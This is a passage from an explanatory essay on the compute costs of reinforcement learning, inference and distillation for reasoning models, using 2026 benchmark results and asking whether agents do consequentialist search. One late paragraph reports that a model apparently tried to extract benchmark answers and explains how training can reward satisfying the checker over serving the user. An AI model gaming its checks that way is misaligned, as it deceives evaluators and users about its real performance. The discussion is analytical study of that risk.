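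The low information per attempt doesn't explain this difference by itself. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient, it would need 10,000 times as much computation to reach any given score, but each tenfold increase would still help as much as before. For the curve to be flatter, the yield has to fall as training goes on, perhaps because the chains get longer and each result takes more tokens.

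Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first because it used so little compute. By Ord's rough estimate, it added about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models. Raising that to 10% of pretraining compute would hardly change the total. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this equal split in July 2025.

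Ord estimates that another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a million times as much reinforcement learning. Ord assumes that replacing a hundredfold increase in training takes a thousandfold increase in inference. At Jones's rate for Hex, inference would have to increase 225-fold and reinforcement learning about 50,000-fold, which is still too expensive for the near future.

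Smaller increases can still be worthwhile. At Ord's exchange rate, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning reduces the inference needed by a factor of ten, so a is 0.5 in the formula for the best split. Reinforcement learning should then take half as much computation as all uses of the model combined. If those uses will total 10²⁶ operations over the model's lifetime, reinforcement learning should take 5 × 10²⁵, several times the roughly 10²⁵ that Ord gives for pretraining.

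Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the exchange rate. Ord had to read slopes off a few points on charts that mostly lacked numbers, and OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was a small part of the total. The reply cites a later scaling study in which an improved training method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. Doubling the slope of Ord's curve would make reinforcement learning scale as well as inference. But that study used much less compute than o1 and o3, so it shows that the rate can change, but not what it is for the largest models.

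### New abilities or likelier successes

Researchers disagree about whether this training adds new abilities or only makes models more likely to succeed at what they could already do. The experiments described earlier give some support to both views.

Ord's account falls between these. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that was probably derived from it. With chains of the same length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of chains about 30 times as long. Epoch AI agrees that longer outputs explain much of the benefit, but adds that some agent tasks became possible that the earlier models could not have done with any amount of inference.

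The two descriptions can fit the same change. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy per step to 99%, it succeeds 37% of the time. Someone looking at single steps would say that training made an existing success slightly more likely, while someone who runs the whole task a hundred times would say that the model has gained an ability. The second description is more useful for thinking about cost, because nobody runs a long task 38,000 times if each attempt costs several dollars.

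Researchers also disagree about where the gains appear. Ord suspects that training on so few bits produces deep skill in the subjects that developers choose and little improvement elsewhere. The results of Singh and colleagues partly fit this. They trained their model only on mathematics, and its score rose by 18 percentage points on AIME problems but by about two on graduate-level science questions and a set of varied reasoning puzzles. However, those smaller gains came with much shorter answers, so the model carried over some of what it had learned about when to stop.

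### Distilling long reasoning

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the results of a larger model's compute-intensive search. The large model solves many problems, the developer keeps the good solutions, and the small model learns to predict them token by token. The small model gets more information this way than it would from reinforcement learning, because it learns from every token of a successful solution.

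Suppose the large model uses 10¹² operations per token and writes 100,000 solutions of 20,000 tokens each, for a total of 2 × 10²¹ operations. Training a student with a hundredth of the parameters on these solutions adds only about 3%. If the student solves new problems with chains of the same length, using it instead of the large model saves as many operations as were spent after about 104,000 answers, by the break-even formula for amortization. A widely used model may answer that many questions within minutes.

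Imitation can fail if the student model learns the form of the reasoning without being able to do it. Singh and colleagues compared their method with TokenSkip, which trains a model to imitate shortened chains of reasoning. TokenSkip cut the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 39.8% to 19.4% and made its answers longer. Reinforcement learning can also build on distillation. When Singh and colleagues applied their method to a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy rose from 40.5% to 43.8%.

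Distillation, along with better software and chips, lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Epoch AI estimates that this cost falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold per year.

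At the fastest of these rates, a task that costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. The true decline may be slower, because heavily distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work, and a model can probably become too small to be a capable agent. Developers who always use the newest model for the hardest tasks won't see their bills fall this way.

### What an answer costs in 2026

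In February 2025, language models could not solve most of the research-level physics problems in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025). By October 2026, agents could solve nearly all the problems in a similar test, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which consists of 50 unpublished research calculations that would each take a world expert about a day or less. The agents could search the literature and write programs, with no limit on tokens. The table gives the results with internet access and the costs at the providers' list prices.

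| Model | Solved, of 50 | Total cost | Cost per right answer | Tokens written per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116 | $2.37 | 18,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240 | $5.23 | 143,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95 | $2.79 | 115,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $37 | $1.39 | 460,000 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $312 | $14.84 | 194,000 |

GPT-6 Astra, the best model, wrote the fewest tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote 25 times as many and solved little more than half of the problems. Better training can therefore replace a great deal of search, as it did in Hex. DeepSeek's right answers were the cheapest because of its low token price, but a physicist without an answer key couldn't tell them from its wrong ones.

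GPT-6 Astra read about 40 tokens for each one it wrote, including papers, program outputs and its own earlier work. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once, so small differences in the scores may be due to chance, but the best model's ranking is fairly secure. It solved every problem that any other agent solved, and several answers that first looked wrong turned out to be right when the experts found errors in their own solutions.

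Mathematical proofs have a reliable checker, so an agent can keep trying until a proof passes. PutnamBench has 672 problems from a university competition, written in the proof-checking language Lean. According to *Beyond the Library* (2026), AlephProver solved 94% of them at an average of $54 per problem, and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 86.5% at about $168 per problem, an estimate based on the chips used.

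The hardest problems cost far more than the average. For *h1* (2026), GPT-5.5 made eight more attempts at each of two problems, succeeding seven times on one and once on the other. Those 16 attempts cost $7,939, more than half of the total for all 672 problems. Stopping each attempt once it had cost as much as the cheapest successful attempt at the same problem would have saved about a quarter of the $7,939.

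Prices are also an uncertain guide to computation. The system in *Beyond the Library* cost less than $5 per problem on a flat-rate subscription, but the same work would have cost about $29 at per-token prices.

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents in unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports the model's score and the cost of the whole test at different levels of reasoning effort. In one setup, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, while in the other it also kept its earlier reasoning, in shortened form when the record grew long.

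| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Cost | Earlier reasoning kept | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Thinking more about each move made the test cheaper, because the model needed fewer moves and each move it avoided saved a round of reading and writing. Keeping the earlier reasoning saved even more, because the model didn't have to work out the same things again. The same change had already tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The cost of search therefore depends a lot on the program around the model.

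TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November. Systems with much smaller budgets also score well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) describes a contest for open-source systems that run without an internet connection. The winner scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. On the older ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

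### Is this consequentialist search?

Many of these systems search without considering the wider consequences of their outputs. A program that looks for a proof ranks candidates by whether they are valid, and doesn't predict what will happen when someone reads the proof. A coding agent that runs its tests observes the result of each attempt instead of predicting it. It can do this because a failed test does no damage. An agent that negotiates a contract can't try ten different offers on the same customer and keep the one that went best, so it has to predict how the customer would respond to each offer.

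ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the definition. The agent has to find out how each game works, infer what counts as winning, and plan a route to it. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of a game in its own compact shorthand and used them to keep track of the situation and plan its actions. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. GPT-6 Astra was planning with a model of the world, and no programmer supplied that model or the planner. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a critic who has long argued that AI needs explicit world models, sees this as a real advance. But he says that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects GPT-6 Astra to do best where someone can verify its answers.

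These searches still depend mostly on learned habits. Training determines which approaches the model tries first, when it backtracks, and when it stops. GPT-6 Astra could solve physics problems using 18,000 tokens each because it rarely wrote down a useless idea, much as AlphaZero's policy limits its search to a few good moves.

A user usually states the goal in the prompt, and a proof checker, a set of tests or the model itself checks whether an answer meets it. People also still choose which problems are worth solving. Chandra and colleagues had the impression that agents asked to invent physics problems concentrated on uninteresting details, and that agents were poor at switching to a related, easier problem when the original proved too hard, but they couldn't measure either tendency.

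A model could also acquire a goal during training, not only from the prompt. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the training checker accepts, which can leave a model with habits that satisfy the checker instead of serving the user. GPT-5.3-Codex's attempt to extract the answers in the Meta-Agent Challenge may be an example. Such behaviour could come from a learned habit or from a goal represented inside the model, and the amount of compute a search uses doesn't show which.

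Today's models could serve as the top level of a consequentialist agent if they were given a fixed goal in the prompt and run in a loop. At GPT-6 Astra's average cost per physics problem, searching this thoroughly would cost about $23 a day for ten decisions and about $23,000 a day for all 10,000 decisions in the earlier example. Three years of price declines at Epoch AI's estimated rates would reduce the larger figure to between $23 and $190 a day. Time would then be the tighter limit. At 100 tokens per second, 18,000 tokens take three minutes, and an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day has less than nine seconds for each.
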